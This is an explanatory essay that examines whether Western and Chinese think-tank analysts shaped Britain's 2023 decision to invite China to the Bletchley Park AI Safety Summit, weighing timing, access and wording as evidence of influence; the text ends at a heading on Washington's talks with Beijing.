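# China analysts and Western decisions to include Beijing in AI safety diplomacy

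## What did engagement-minded analysts say about China and AI risk before the decisions were made?

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first major international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and invited China. Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. Their meeting led to the first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

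Before either event, researchers and think tanks in Britain, the United States and China had been writing that influential Chinese people shared Western fears about AI and that Beijing should be included in talks about them. This work can be called engagement-oriented analysis. Part of it came from bridging organizations, which explain Chinese AI safety research to foreigners and foreign research to Chinese readers. Sceptics of engagement, the politicians and analysts whom much of the press called hawks, expected such talks to gain little or to help Beijing. Both governments later did roughly what the engagement camp had recommended. It is much harder to establish whether they did so because of the recommendation, and the first step is to check what the analysts had written and when.

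### Terms and circumstances

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the models that count as frontier keep changing. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a bridging organization in Beijing, counted GPT-3.5 as frontier but not its predecessor GPT-3, a threshold that already looks dated. The organizers of the Bletchley summit also worried about narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering.

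Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July 2023 two OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a post that nobody had a way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI. They also doubted that the standard training method, in which people rate a model's answers, would keep working once models became more capable than the raters. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats their post as typical of the fears that delegates brought to Bletchley.

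Chinese statements about AI safety are also hard to interpret because *anquan* means both safety and security. Concordia AI translates it as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may be concerned about runaway systems, hacking, or politically unacceptable chatbot output. On 11 October 2023, a Chinese standards committee issued a draft on the *anquan* of generative AI. *AI Safety in China #4*, an issue of Concordia AI's English newsletter, reported that the draft listed 31 hazards, including discrimination and violations of socialist core values, but left out frontier risks. Agreement that AI should be "safe" was therefore easy to find in China in 2023, but it didn't necessarily show concern about frontier risks.

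Diplomats classify talks by who attends. Track 1 talks, such as those in Geneva, are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders, and Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. Analysts organise and attend the unofficial tracks, so these are a likely way for ideas to get from a think tank to a minister. But few of these talks were about AI risk. Concordia counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, and only two dealt mainly with frontier AI. Organisers also tend to promise confidentiality. IAPS's guide *International AI safety dialogues* suggests the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps people speak candidly but makes it harder to trace an idea to its source later.

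Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor. Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, it dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the controls against their will. It tightened the controls again in October 2023, shortly before the summit. In 2022 about nine in ten American adults regarded China as a competitor or an enemy, according to *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers*, a commentary published that year by the Center for a New American Security. The commentary draws on conversations with retired Chinese military leaders, who saw the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI" as a bad-faith way around negotiations on autonomous weapons. American observers doubted that China was serious about those negotiations.

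British officials had spoken of a "golden era" in relations with China as recently as 2015, but Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had since described Chinese penetration of every sector of the British economy. Air Street Press, the publication of a venture investor, cited that finding when it argued against inviting China, along with grievances that included Chinese state money in British universities and the Chinese military's hiring of former Royal Air Force pilots. In September 2023 a spying allegation, which Beijing called "completely fabricated", coincided with public uncertainty over the guest list, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily mocked London's "flip-flopping". According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), others expected Britain to move closer to the American approach, while its own ambition to become a technology "superpower"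 required involving China somehow.

### Who had published what

The text that bears most directly on the summit came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation that had held a small expert workshop on what the summit should be for. Garfinkel and Heim wrote up the ideas in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which *On the UK Summit*, a later review of the period, dates to 10 July 2023, about a month after Britain announced the summit. Several workshop attendees saw the summit as a "unique and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance, because the OECD, the G7 and any meeting that Washington started would probably leave China out. Garfinkel and Heim said that the post was not a consensus statement and that one attendee opposed inviting China. They also warned that the invitation might dampen other guests'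 enthusiasm and increase discord, and that some subjects would be hard to discuss freely with Chinese representatives present.

On the same day the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a long paper by its China specialist Matt Sheehan. Sheehan (2023) examined three sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI (the last still in draft), and traced where their ideas had come from. He complained that foreigners either dismissed these rules or used them as a prop, as when Senator Chuck Schumer warned against letting China "write the rules of the road". Sheehan wanted policymakers to study the rules and learn from devices such as the algorithm registry, a government database in which developers must file information on how they train their systems. In his summary, he did not claim that Chinese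 leaders feared an AI catastrophe, and he named information control as a central goal of all three measures. More than a year later, Sheehan (2024) reported in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still entangled with geopolitical competition.

A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) backed official American dialogue with China on AI safety as early as December 2019. Sheehan, Kerry and Meltzer (2023) published *Can Democracies Cooperate with China on AI Research?* in January 2023.

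Huw Roberts, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote to the *Financial Times* urging that China be invited to the AI Safety Summit. According to a summary by Air Street Press, which disagreed with him, the letter argued that the risks crossed borders and that China's head start in regulating AI would make its experience "invaluable" to the summit. He argued the case again in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of short expert views from the London defence institute. There he referred to "the decision to invite China", so this second text can only have influenced what came after the invitation, such as how much of the programme the Chinese delegation could join.

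Concordia AI, which also traded as Concordia Consulting, launched its English newsletter with *AI Safety in China #1*, an issue about August 2023. Its first full report, *State of AI Safety in China*, followed on 23 October, with about 160 pages on Chinese regulation, diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion and company practice. A forum post, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, reproduced the executive summary. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, a former investment banker, was also a policy affiliate of GovAI, according to his entry for the Singapore conference SCAI (2023). GovAI's post relied on one of its own scholars, Fynn Heide, for its judgement of Chinese policy. Because Concordia and GovAI drew on the same small group of people, a reader in government could not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

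### Five claims

Together, these texts and their later defenders make five claims: that some Chinese scientists and officials fear a catastrophe from AI; that Beijing will take part in international meetings and sign what they produce; that taking part will strengthen safety policy inside China; that official contact, once begun, will continue; and that governments can keep safety separate from their technological rivalry. A reader could accept any of these claims without the rest. The analysts supported some of them much better than others.

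As evidence that people in China shared the fear of catastrophe, Garfinkel and Heim pointed to prominent Chinese academics who had signed the statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. Their evidence about officials was weaker. They could say only that "Chinese actors" had been signalling an interest in global AI governance, and a government may want to take part in that for reasons other than fear. Concordia gave more evidence in its October report. A few Chinese experts had voiced worries as early as 2016, GPT-3 prompted more academics to do so from 2020, and in 2023 the subject reached the main stages of Chinese AI conferences. In the report's summary, Concordia also said the government was interested in keeping AI under human control and out of extremists' hands. It acknowledged that data on public opinion were poor, though one survey suggests that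 both scholars and the public in China see existential risks in human-level AI and still want it built.

The best evidence on this point came too late to affect the invitation. That October, Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park in England and declared that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. The conveners included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper published around the same time, warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Two of its 24 authors, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on an expert committee on AI governance under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, as Concordia's newsletter pointed out. Such advisers are closer to the state than ordinary signatories, though they don't decide its policy.

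Engagement-minded analysts forecast only conditionally that Beijing would come and sign. Garfinkel and Heim thought China was more likely to adopt a framework if it could regard itself as a "co-creator" than if Western states wrote the principles first and invited it afterwards. They hoped for at least a joint statement that extreme risks were a global priority, but did not predict that China would sign one. Concordia cautioned that cooperation depended on picking the right forum and that China clearly preferred the United Nations, which was at odds with a summit held outside the UN, in Buckinghamshire. Xi repeated that preference in his Global AI Governance Initiative of 18 October 2023, two weeks before the delegates met.

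The third claim, about policy inside China, was consequential but had little evidence behind it. Heide argued at the workshop that the summit could influence China for the better, and the post gave as a reason the temporary "plasticity" of Chinese AI policy while the country was still drafting its rules. According to Concordia, China had built powerful instruments, including the registry and security reviews, but did not use them against frontier risks. Its laboratories were largely passive, and the tests they disclosed mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content. There was plenty of room for improvement, but little evidence that a foreign summit would bring it about. One possible test of the claim is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from February 2025 and which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI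 safety institutes. Roberts argued largely the reverse, that Britain should learn from China. He also thought that safety measures would fail without Chinese agreement, since someone refused dangerous biological information by one country's system could get it from another's.

Garfinkel and Heim warned that bringing China in at a later summit might be "much less impactful" than including it in the first. They also listed a commitment to annual summits among the outcomes worth seeking. They hoped contact would last, but gave no reason why any government would keep it going after the first meeting, when hosts change and elections intervene.

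The idea that safety can be kept apart from rivalry has the longest history. In 2019 the Carnegie commentary endorsed a proposal from the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, for official dialogue with China and Russia on nuclear command, military AI and AI safety. It argued that such talks could make relations among the great powers more stable while the United States kept trying to lead. After Bletchley, Robert Trager of GovAI pointed out in a *TIME* article republished by CNAS (2023) that Washington and Moscow, though on bad terms, had agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty is a real precedent, but it mostly restrained third countries, and an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the two signatories.

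Some supporters of contact saw it as a way of competing. CNAS's *To Stay Ahead of China in AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China* (April 2023) recommended keeping ties wherever the United States gained disproportionately, as in talent and computing hardware, and cutting the others. Roberts was less optimistic about cooperation than his letter alone would suggest. *Global AI governance*, which he published with Hine and colleagues in *International Affairs* in 2024, counted AI's central role in competition between states among the obstacles to substantive cooperation, and favored strengthening the weak institutions that already existed over founding ambitious new ones.

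### Disaster amnesia

On 30 May 2023, six weeks before the GovAI post, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both researchers at CNAS, took a much darker view of China in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs. Like the engagement camp, they thought AI accidents could be catastrophic and the damage could spread across borders. But they thought the danger was greatest in China, and they had a mechanism to explain why.

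The Chinese authorities suppress or cut short media coverage of disasters. Citizens who never learn what happened cannot demand reform, officials feel no pressure to draw lessons, and businesses take risks with safety because they face few consequences for mistakes. Drexel and Kelley called the outcome "disaster amnesia" and thought it helped to explain why nearly four in five Chinese respondents in an Ipsos survey saw more benefit than risk in AI, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. They thought two things made the problem worse. A challenger trying to overtake an incumbent accepts more risk, and Beijing aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Local officials also have good career reasons to hide accidents.

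They drew their evidence from past crises. Public anger over poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision in 2011 led to scapegoating and announcements of reform, but these had limited effect on safety. The government concealed the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, then spent $850 million on health mechanisms meant to prevent a repeat, but followed a similar path with COVID-19. By the time it acknowledged on 20 January 2020 that the virus spread between people, seven million travellers had left Wuhan.

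This record of how the Chinese state treats bad news is hard to dispute, but extending it to AI laboratories relies on analogy. The CNAS analysts granted that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis and that the United States, as the leader, ran a high risk of damaging failures itself. The survey figure covers the general public, while GovAI and Concordia were writing about scientists. However, Concordia's findings on passive laboratories and narrow testing fit the CNAS picture rather well.

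The two sides were divided over the standing of the Chinese scientists who were worried about AI. Garfinkel and Heim read their signatures on the CAIS statement as a sign of interest in safety that diplomacy could build on. Joe Webster asked about the same signatures that summer in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Drexel said it was unclear how much influence the signatories had. Kelley wondered whether Chinese support for international standards was "all for show", and recalled what had happened to the doctors who raised the alarm in Wuhan. Neither side had shown how a scientist's fear of AI reaches the leadership. Sheehan's paper comes closest to an answer. Academics and journalists who documented the plight of food delivery workers got protections for them into the rules on recommendation algorithms, and Tencent got the alarming word "deepfakes" replaced with the bland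 "deep synthesis" in the rules on synthetic media. Outsiders can therefore shape Chinese regulation, at least on matters that do not threaten a national ambition.

It is also unclear whether the CNAS argument supports inviting Beijing. Drexel and Kelley wanted tighter limits on the flow of easily weaponised research to China and closer monitoring of foreign laboratories, but they also wanted American diplomats to champion global safety standards. If accidents are most likely where officials conceal them, other governments have more reason to want to communicate with those officials but less reason to trust what they are told. Drexel emphasised the lack of trust in the interview, where he advised against expecting China to keep to any norm without solid verification. He thought it was too early to tell whether Beijing would tie AI to its other disputes with Washington, as it had done with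 climate, and said it might not because it wanted to be seen as a leader in AI governance. By the time of the *TIME* article in November 2023 he was less hopeful, and cited climate, space debris and biological risks as shared concerns that American diplomats had tried to treat separately from other disputes.

### How to tell influence from agreement

When a government does what an analyst recommended, the analyst's admirers and enemies both conclude that the recommendation caused the decision. Four tests make it harder to draw that conclusion by accident.

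Dates usually show whether an analysis was available before a decision, and one that wasn't needs no further checking. The GovAI post, Sheehan's paper and Roberts's letter were all available before Britain invited China.

Meetings, briefings, advisory posts and shared staff all count as access to the people who decided, but publication alone does not, since ministers ignore most of what think tanks publish. The GovAI post is slight evidence against such access, because Garfinkel and Heim wrote that GovAI organised the workshop "without government involvement". Officials may have read the result, but that needs separate evidence.

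A minister who gave the "co-creator" argument or spoke of a closing window would be a much better sign of the analysts' influence than one who remarked that AI crosses borders, which anybody might think of unaided. Shared wording can also start with the government. Concordia's Spring 2024 edition uses the same definition of frontier AI as the British summit, and in that case the analysts took the wording from the government.

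The most important test is whether the decision would have been likely without the analysis. It is also the hardest to run, because it concerns something that did not happen. The best available approach is to look for people who reached the same conclusion for other reasons. Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative chairman of the Commons Defence Committee, called for China's inclusion by analogy with the international regulation of nuclear power, according to Air Street Press. Britain's wish to be a technology superpower, which Chatham House stressed, was also a reason to have some Chinese presence. The more such reasons there were, the less credit the analysts can claim for the decision.

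Concordia's first report was the fullest survey of its subject, but it came too late to have caused Britain's invitation to China. It appeared on 23 October 2023, nine days before the summit opened and more than a month after Britain had confirmed the invitation. It seems to have had a later, more modest role. Concordia says that Tse shared it with other people at the summit and that the organisation briefed more than a dozen bodies on it, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Concordia's examples include no government department.

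This result covers only one document and one decision. Concordia's staff may have talked to British officials earlier, and Tse's connection with GovAI gave him another channel, but any claim of influence through these routes needs its own evidence. The report was in circulation before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, so for the American decision the question is who in Washington had read it. The second edition could not have influenced the decision to hold the Geneva talks, because Concordia published it on 14 May 2024, the day the delegations met.

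## How did Britain come to invite China to Bletchley, and what part did analysts play?

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023 during a visit to the United States. Downing Street at first said only that it would invite "like-minded" countries. Devlin (2023), in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, took this on 8 June as a sign that China would be left out. A little over three months later, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited Beijing. Analysts who wanted China to attend could therefore have changed the government's mind during those months, if it had initially meant to exclude China.

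### From "like-minded" countries to an invitation

Some of the earliest calls to include China came from politicians in Sunak's own party. Devlin quoted Tobias Ellwood, the defence committee chairman, who compared AI with nuclear power and wanted strict international rules. He argued that without "total buy-in from the start" no border would contain the threat. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the Commons foreign affairs committee, said Britain needed to understand Chinese AI better and should try to agree global standards. Downing Street declined to comment. Both MPs spoke a month before GovAI published its case for inviting China.

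Later that month ministers were still listing their partners without China. In a video for an event that Chatham House ran with Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute, Chloe Smith, who was standing in as science secretary, named the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the United States. Blair, the former prime minister, told the event that Britain needed close partnerships on regulation and mentioned the United States and the European Union. Smith also said her department was working with think tanks to put expert views "at the heart of this debate". Bronwen Maddox, Chatham House's director, remarked that officials knew they wanted to do something and had three months to work out what, which made it a good moment for anybody with a proposal.

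During these weeks, GovAI held its workshop on the summit's aims. Garfinkel and Heim sorted the suggestions into six kinds of result, from joint statements by governments to commitments by AI companies. They argued that Western-led forums would leave China out, and that global governance of AI would probably fail without it, because careless development there could threaten the security of every other state. They added that export controls on chips would only delay Chinese developers who wanted to build high-risk models, and that the United Nations, which did include China, was struggling to make progress.

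They also answered the fear that Chinese guests would stifle discussion by saying that smaller groups could meet separately. They suggested that the organisers ask the other likely participants for their views before deciding. The write-up names only one attendee, Heide, who volunteered, so outsiders cannot tell who else heard the argument in the room.

About a week later, a much better-known figure, Sir Patrick Vallance, also called for China to be included. Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the Tony Blair Institute's Future of Britain conference that China was doing important work on AI and raising legitimate questions about how to respond to it, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). "It doesn't seem sensible to me to exclude them", he said. The government had still not confirmed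 that it intended to include China.

On 10 August the British government appointed two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to prepare the summit. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm bulletin about the appointments, listed China's participation among the unsettled questions, along with who in government was in charge. But that month the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed a report by the Japanese business daily Nikkei, whose sources in the two governments said that Britain was "keen" to invite China and that Japan had told London it would not support the idea. Tokyo thought it too early to bring China into top-level discussions before the G7 had reached some agreement. The alternatives under discussion included a summit for G7 leaders only. Japan also wanted to protect the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had launched in May and Tokyo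 hoped to lead.

Others kept pressing in public for China to be invited while Britain said nothing about the guest list. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, thought the summit could be a "turning point" if a Chinese delegation came. O'Callaghan (2023), in *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*, reported on 23 August that Tegmark had also warned that leaving China out could make matters worse, because Beijing might conclude that the West was trying to turn AI into a weapon against it.

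The choice still looked open to outsiders in September, when Bradford (2023) wrote that the biggest decision facing British officials was whether to invite China or hold a more exclusive gathering for the G7 and other countries that wanted to protect liberal democracy. She argued that rules that left out China would have limited effect, but that a summit with Chinese delegates could not deal with governments that use AI for surveillance at home.

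By the middle of the month, according to Air Street Press, which opposed the invitation, press reports said that China would attend "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines, over the objections of the United States, the EU and Japan. China Daily, which wanted a bigger role for China, blamed Washington alone. Although the two outlets agreed about little else, their agreement about Washington is weak corroboration, because their sentences on the subject are so alike that they probably had a common origin. The evidence for Japan's objection is better. Nikkei learned of it from officials, and Huw Roberts also counted Japan among the invitation's detractors in his contribution to RUSI's set of expert views.

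Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, saying Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations ...". The timing was bad, because the spying allegation against a parliamentary researcher, who denied it, had surfaced only days earlier. Heren (2023), in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*, reported that Sunak had confronted the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in India over interference in British democracy, but that Downing Street still insisted Britain "must be in the room" with China. Conservative critics of the invitation included two former party leaders, Liz Truss and Sir Iain Duncan Smith.

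On the same day, an MP asked the science department what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The department's reply, which the UK Parliament published on 17 October, repeated Cleverly's sentence almost word for word. The department added that the government had decided the invitation was in the national interest and would use the summit to encourage "a global approach" to risks that were international by nature, but it did not describe any assessment.

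Beijing accepted before the summit, although British ministers sounded unsure of it almost to the end. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* reports that the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told BBC radio in the week before the summit that the Chinese had accepted, "but we'll wait to see everyone who actually turns up". On 31 October The National (2023) expected a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, including representatives of the Foreign Ministry, companies and universities.

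### Who decided

The decision to invite China was Sunak's, at least politically. HuffPost UK called it "the prime minister's decision" when Cleverly announced it, and The Independent described Sunak rebuffing calls from his own party to reverse it. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* recounts that Sunak asked Elon Musk about the invitation in their interview around the time of the summit, and that Musk called China's involvement "essential". A year later, the Carnegie Endowment credited Britain with a "politically challenging but ultimately correct decision".

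The people preparing the summit were not China specialists. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black*, Black had been one of Britain's main negotiators on leaving the EU, the prime minister's sherpa for the G7 and G20 (the official who prepares a leader's summits) and a deputy national security adviser. He would have known what the G7 partners thought of a Chinese delegation. Clifford came from business. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired ARIA, a state body that funds ambitious research. A third, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI.

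Clifford has given the fullest inside account in *Matt Clifford*, an interview that Jordan Schneider published on ChinaTalk in March 2024. He said the government's position "early on" was that it "wasn't credible" to hold an international conversation about governing AI without at least inviting China. He acknowledged that the idea was unpopular with some people in Britain and in Sunak's party.

Clifford's "early on" is hard to date. He worked on the summit for ten weeks, so he started in late August if he was counting back from the opening. Nikkei's report that Britain was keen also dates from August. Either Downing Street's phrase about like-minded countries was a provisional answer in June, before anybody had thought hard about the guest list, or the government changed its mind during the summer and Clifford remembered only the result. The government needed persuading only in the second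 case. Clifford also has some reason to remember the invitation as settled from the start, because he defended it when it was contested.

Clifford recalled that when he and others on the summit team went to Beijing to discuss who should attend, they were "pushing on an open door", probably more than any of them had expected. Officials and companies both wanted to talk. Staff at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, presented the risks they were thinking about, which included autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was struck by how closely the list matched what he would expect in a post on the forum of the effective altruists, a largely Western movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. He could not say how much of the list came from Western sources.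 Schneider was not at all surprised and thought the overlap came from the West.

The engagement camp's best-supported claim was that Chinese scientists shared Western fears. Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, was surprised when he encountered those shared fears in person, which suggests the claim was not important to the decision. He might have known that some Chinese academics were worried and been surprised only by how closely their vocabulary matched his own. Even so, he gives credibility as the reason for the invitation and describes shared concern as something the team discovered along the way.

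Clifford did know some China analysis, though. He had spent four years writing a newsletter largely about AI, China and public funding of research, and he told Schneider that he had long listened to ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology and American policy towards it. Years of following such work can make an idea seem like common sense to an official who could not name the article that convinced him. This kind of influence is real but almost impossible to trace, so it would be wrong to credit any particular institute with it.

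### A like-minded meeting inside the global one

Britain seems to have excluded Chinese officials from particular sessions at Bletchley, most importantly a meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. Short accounts usually say that Britain admitted them only on the first day, but a commentary in the South China Morning Post put them at Bletchley Park on both days and noted that Britain had not invited them to that meeting. A photograph dated 2 November, the second day, which ChinaTalk reprinted from the government's collection, shows Wu there in a bilateral meeting with Michelle Donelan, the science secretary.

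Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended the closed session at the end of the summit and described it the following week. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar 2023) lists Sunak, the American vice-president Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, the heads of AI and technology companies, and selected civil society groups. It mentions no Chinese participant. One of the questions discussed was how best to engage countries, "including China", in productive discussions about AI policy, which suggests that no Chinese minister was present.

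Clifford told Schneider that the arrangement had two layers. One was meant to be truly global, and the organisers had said "from day one" that they expected it to be thin. The other was among Western countries, and he called it thick and getting thicker. The meeting of like-minded countries that Downing Street had announced in June thus survived as the inner part of a larger event.

The idea of separate sessions could have come from several people. Garfinkel and Heim had suggested in July that side meetings for smaller groups would soften the drawbacks of inviting China, and the final design resembles their suggestion. But hosts of large summits have long arranged smaller meetings, and Black had spent years preparing them. The objections from Tokyo, and apparently from Washington, gave Britain a stronger reason to separate the sessions than Garfinkel and Heim's blog post could. If Washington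 did press for a limited role for China, as China Daily complained, it influenced the terms of the invitation more than any analyst did.

Roberts did not get the terms he wanted for China's participation. In his RUSI piece, he noted that like-minded countries could already meet without China in the G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. He argued that the summit was a rarer chance to draw on Chinese expertise, and urged the organisers to remember this when deciding whether to include China in the central discussions or leave it "largely sidelined". They kept China out of the closing session. China Daily had also demanded that Sunak invite China as "a full participant", but Beijing accepted lesser terms and sent a vice-minister.

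### The advisers and what they can claim

The easiest of the four tests for influence is timing, and most of the people who called for an invitation pass it. Ellwood and Kearns spoke in June, and GovAI and Vallance in July. Tegmark's interview appeared on 23 August, when Britain was probably already inclined to invite China.

Access to ministers varied much more. Ellwood and Kearns were senior MPs of the governing party and Vallance had recently advised the cabinet, so each could reach ministers without going through a newspaper. The Tony Blair Institute had similar standing. At the Chatham House event, Smith had called a report by Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague "compelling". Vallance made his remarks at an event hosted by the institute, but that does not make them its policy.

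Roberts helped develop the National AI Strategy for the British government and later worked at the Tony Blair Institute, according to his RUSI biography, *Huw Roberts*. He probably still knew officials in the field. It is unclear whether any of them asked him about the summit, and a letter to the *Financial Times* doesn't show that they did, since anyone can write one.

GovAI's access is the hardest to judge. It kept the government out of organising the workshop, but the published result was a short, practical guide to a summit that the government had announced without detailed aims. Maddox's remark suggests that officials were looking for such guidance. Some of the summit's results match the post's six categories, including the joint statement, the commitments on testing and the agreement to meet again. But any summit aims for most of these, and Britain had promised in its first announcement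 to work towards a shared approach.

The reasons given in public show little sign of the analysts' influence. Ministers made essentially one argument, that Britain could not deal with a global danger while leaving out a country so prominent in AI. Vallance's version is the closest to Cleverly's, and shares the words "exclude" and "leading", but it is also the most obvious argument to make. Cleverly's statement, the written answer and Clifford's explanation do not include Roberts's point about China's regulatory experience, Tegmark's about Chinese suspicion or GovAI's about letting China help to write the rules.

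Clifford and GovAI both described a brief opportunity to engage China, but for different reasons. GovAI called it "fleeting" because Chinese regulation was still unfinished. Clifford was explaining after the summit why the invitation had been worth making. He thought that in late 2023 Beijing felt far behind in AI and American export controls seemed to be working, so China had reason to engage with others. By the spring of 2024, he thought, Chinese confidence had recovered, and he doubted that a summit that May would have produced even Bletchley's thin agreement.

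The government had set the summit's subject, and analysts fitted their case for inviting China to it. They seem to have taken one example, biological misuse, from the government. When Roberts used dangerous biological information to show why Chinese agreement mattered, he noted that the summit's organisers often used the same example. The science department's written answer also gave biological attacks as one of its two examples of misuse.

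The Carnegie Endowment has the best evidence of access, but it does not claim credit for China's invitation. Cuéllar wrote that its staff had worked "behind the scenes" with Britain to support elements of the summit and identify important issues. By his account, Carnegie argued for an international panel of experts, which became a scientific assessment under Yoshua Bengio, and for an international commitment to test advanced models before release. It also helped sketch out an AI institute and advised on how it might succeed. He credited the British with China's presence, writing that they had "enticed" it to attend along with Brazil, India and Indonesia.

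Carnegie staff may also have given advice about China, since "critical issues" is a broad phrase and Sheehan was on the staff. But think tanks rarely understate their successes, and Cuéllar did not mention such advice when he described Carnegie's part in the summit just after it ended. He had no obvious reason to hide a role in an invitation that Carnegie later praised in public, so his silence is reasonable evidence that Carnegie worked on other issues. Both sides of the debate over inviting China could use Sheehan's research. Air Street Press used his finding that information control came first in Chinese AI regulation to argue against inviting Beijing at all.

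De Zoete's connections with the engagement camp are easy to document from a later date. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more formal structure for the summits. De Zoete was a principal author, with co-authors including Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Sheehan and Scott Singer of Carnegie, Garfinkel, and Chinese scholars such as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The paper suggested an inner group for advanced AI, with members chosen by criteria such as national capability and control over leading developers. China would qualify on those criteria, for the same reason Cleverly had given.

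The memo came out fourteen months after Bletchley. By then the former adviser was working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, was the memo's senior author. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Trager had credited Britain with bringing China to the summit. Officials who run a summit and scholars who study it often meet there and stay in touch, so the later partnership may be a result of Bletchley. The partnership would support a claim of influence only alongside evidence that De Zoete was talking to these people about China in the summer of 2023.

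### Would any host have invited China?

The simplest rival explanation is that a government planning a global meeting on AI would invite the second-largest AI power whatever the think tanks wrote. Clifford's word "credible" and Cleverly's statement both amount to this. It explains why Vallance, Ellwood and Kearns, none of them a China analyst, reached the same conclusion within weeks.

But leaving China out was normal in 2023, as Garfinkel and Heim had observed. Japan wanted the G7 to agree first and suggested a format without Beijing. Britain's own first description of the guest list also suggested that China would be left out, and as late as September Bradford thought a summit was realistic with or without China. Many governments would have chosen the smaller meeting, so the explanation has to include why Britain did not.

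Sunak had reasons to invite China that did not depend on any view about what Chinese scientists feared. Clifford recalled that Sunak believed there was limited time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do what other AI powers could not. A country in that position gains standing mainly by bringing others together, and a summit of the usual allies would have repeated what the G7 was doing under Japanese leadership. Experts told The National on the eve of the summit that the real feat was getting China and the United States into the same conversation. Chatham House thought that Britain probably also wanted China in a new international AI research body, which a meeting of like-minded countries could not have delivered.

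Improving relations with Beijing was a further motive. Global Times' *AI summit a litmus test for UK approach toward China* mentioned the invitation alongside Cleverly's trip to Beijing at the end of August, the first by a British foreign secretary in five years, Sunak's meeting with Li in September, and a report that London was considering closer economic ties. Chinese state media had an interest in describing a thaw, but the trip and the meeting did take place. Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies had already suggested that the invitation might be a friendly gesture to ease relations.

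The spying affair makes a purely diplomatic explanation less likely, because it made friendly gestures toward China politically risky. It also makes it less likely that outside advice persuaded the government at the last minute. A government that was only half persuaded could have used the affair in mid-September as an excuse to invite China to a later side event, or to say that the time was wrong. Sunak went ahead within days, which suggests that he had decided before the story broke and cared about the result.

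Britain would therefore probably have invited China without GovAI's post or Roberts's letter, though this is hardly certain. It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had argued for an invitation in June and July, when the government had few detailed aims and its closest partners wanted China left out. The MPs, Vallance and the researchers may together have assured Downing Street that the invitation would have respectable defenders, which a prime minister facing a revolt in his party would value. If so, the analysts helped make the decision politically easier, as did people who had never studied Chinese AI policy. Official papers from that summer, which British governments normally keep closed for twenty years, could show whether anybody around Sunak had read the GovAI post before officials told Nikkei that Britain was keen to invite China.

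## Why did Washington agree to talk to Beijing about AI?

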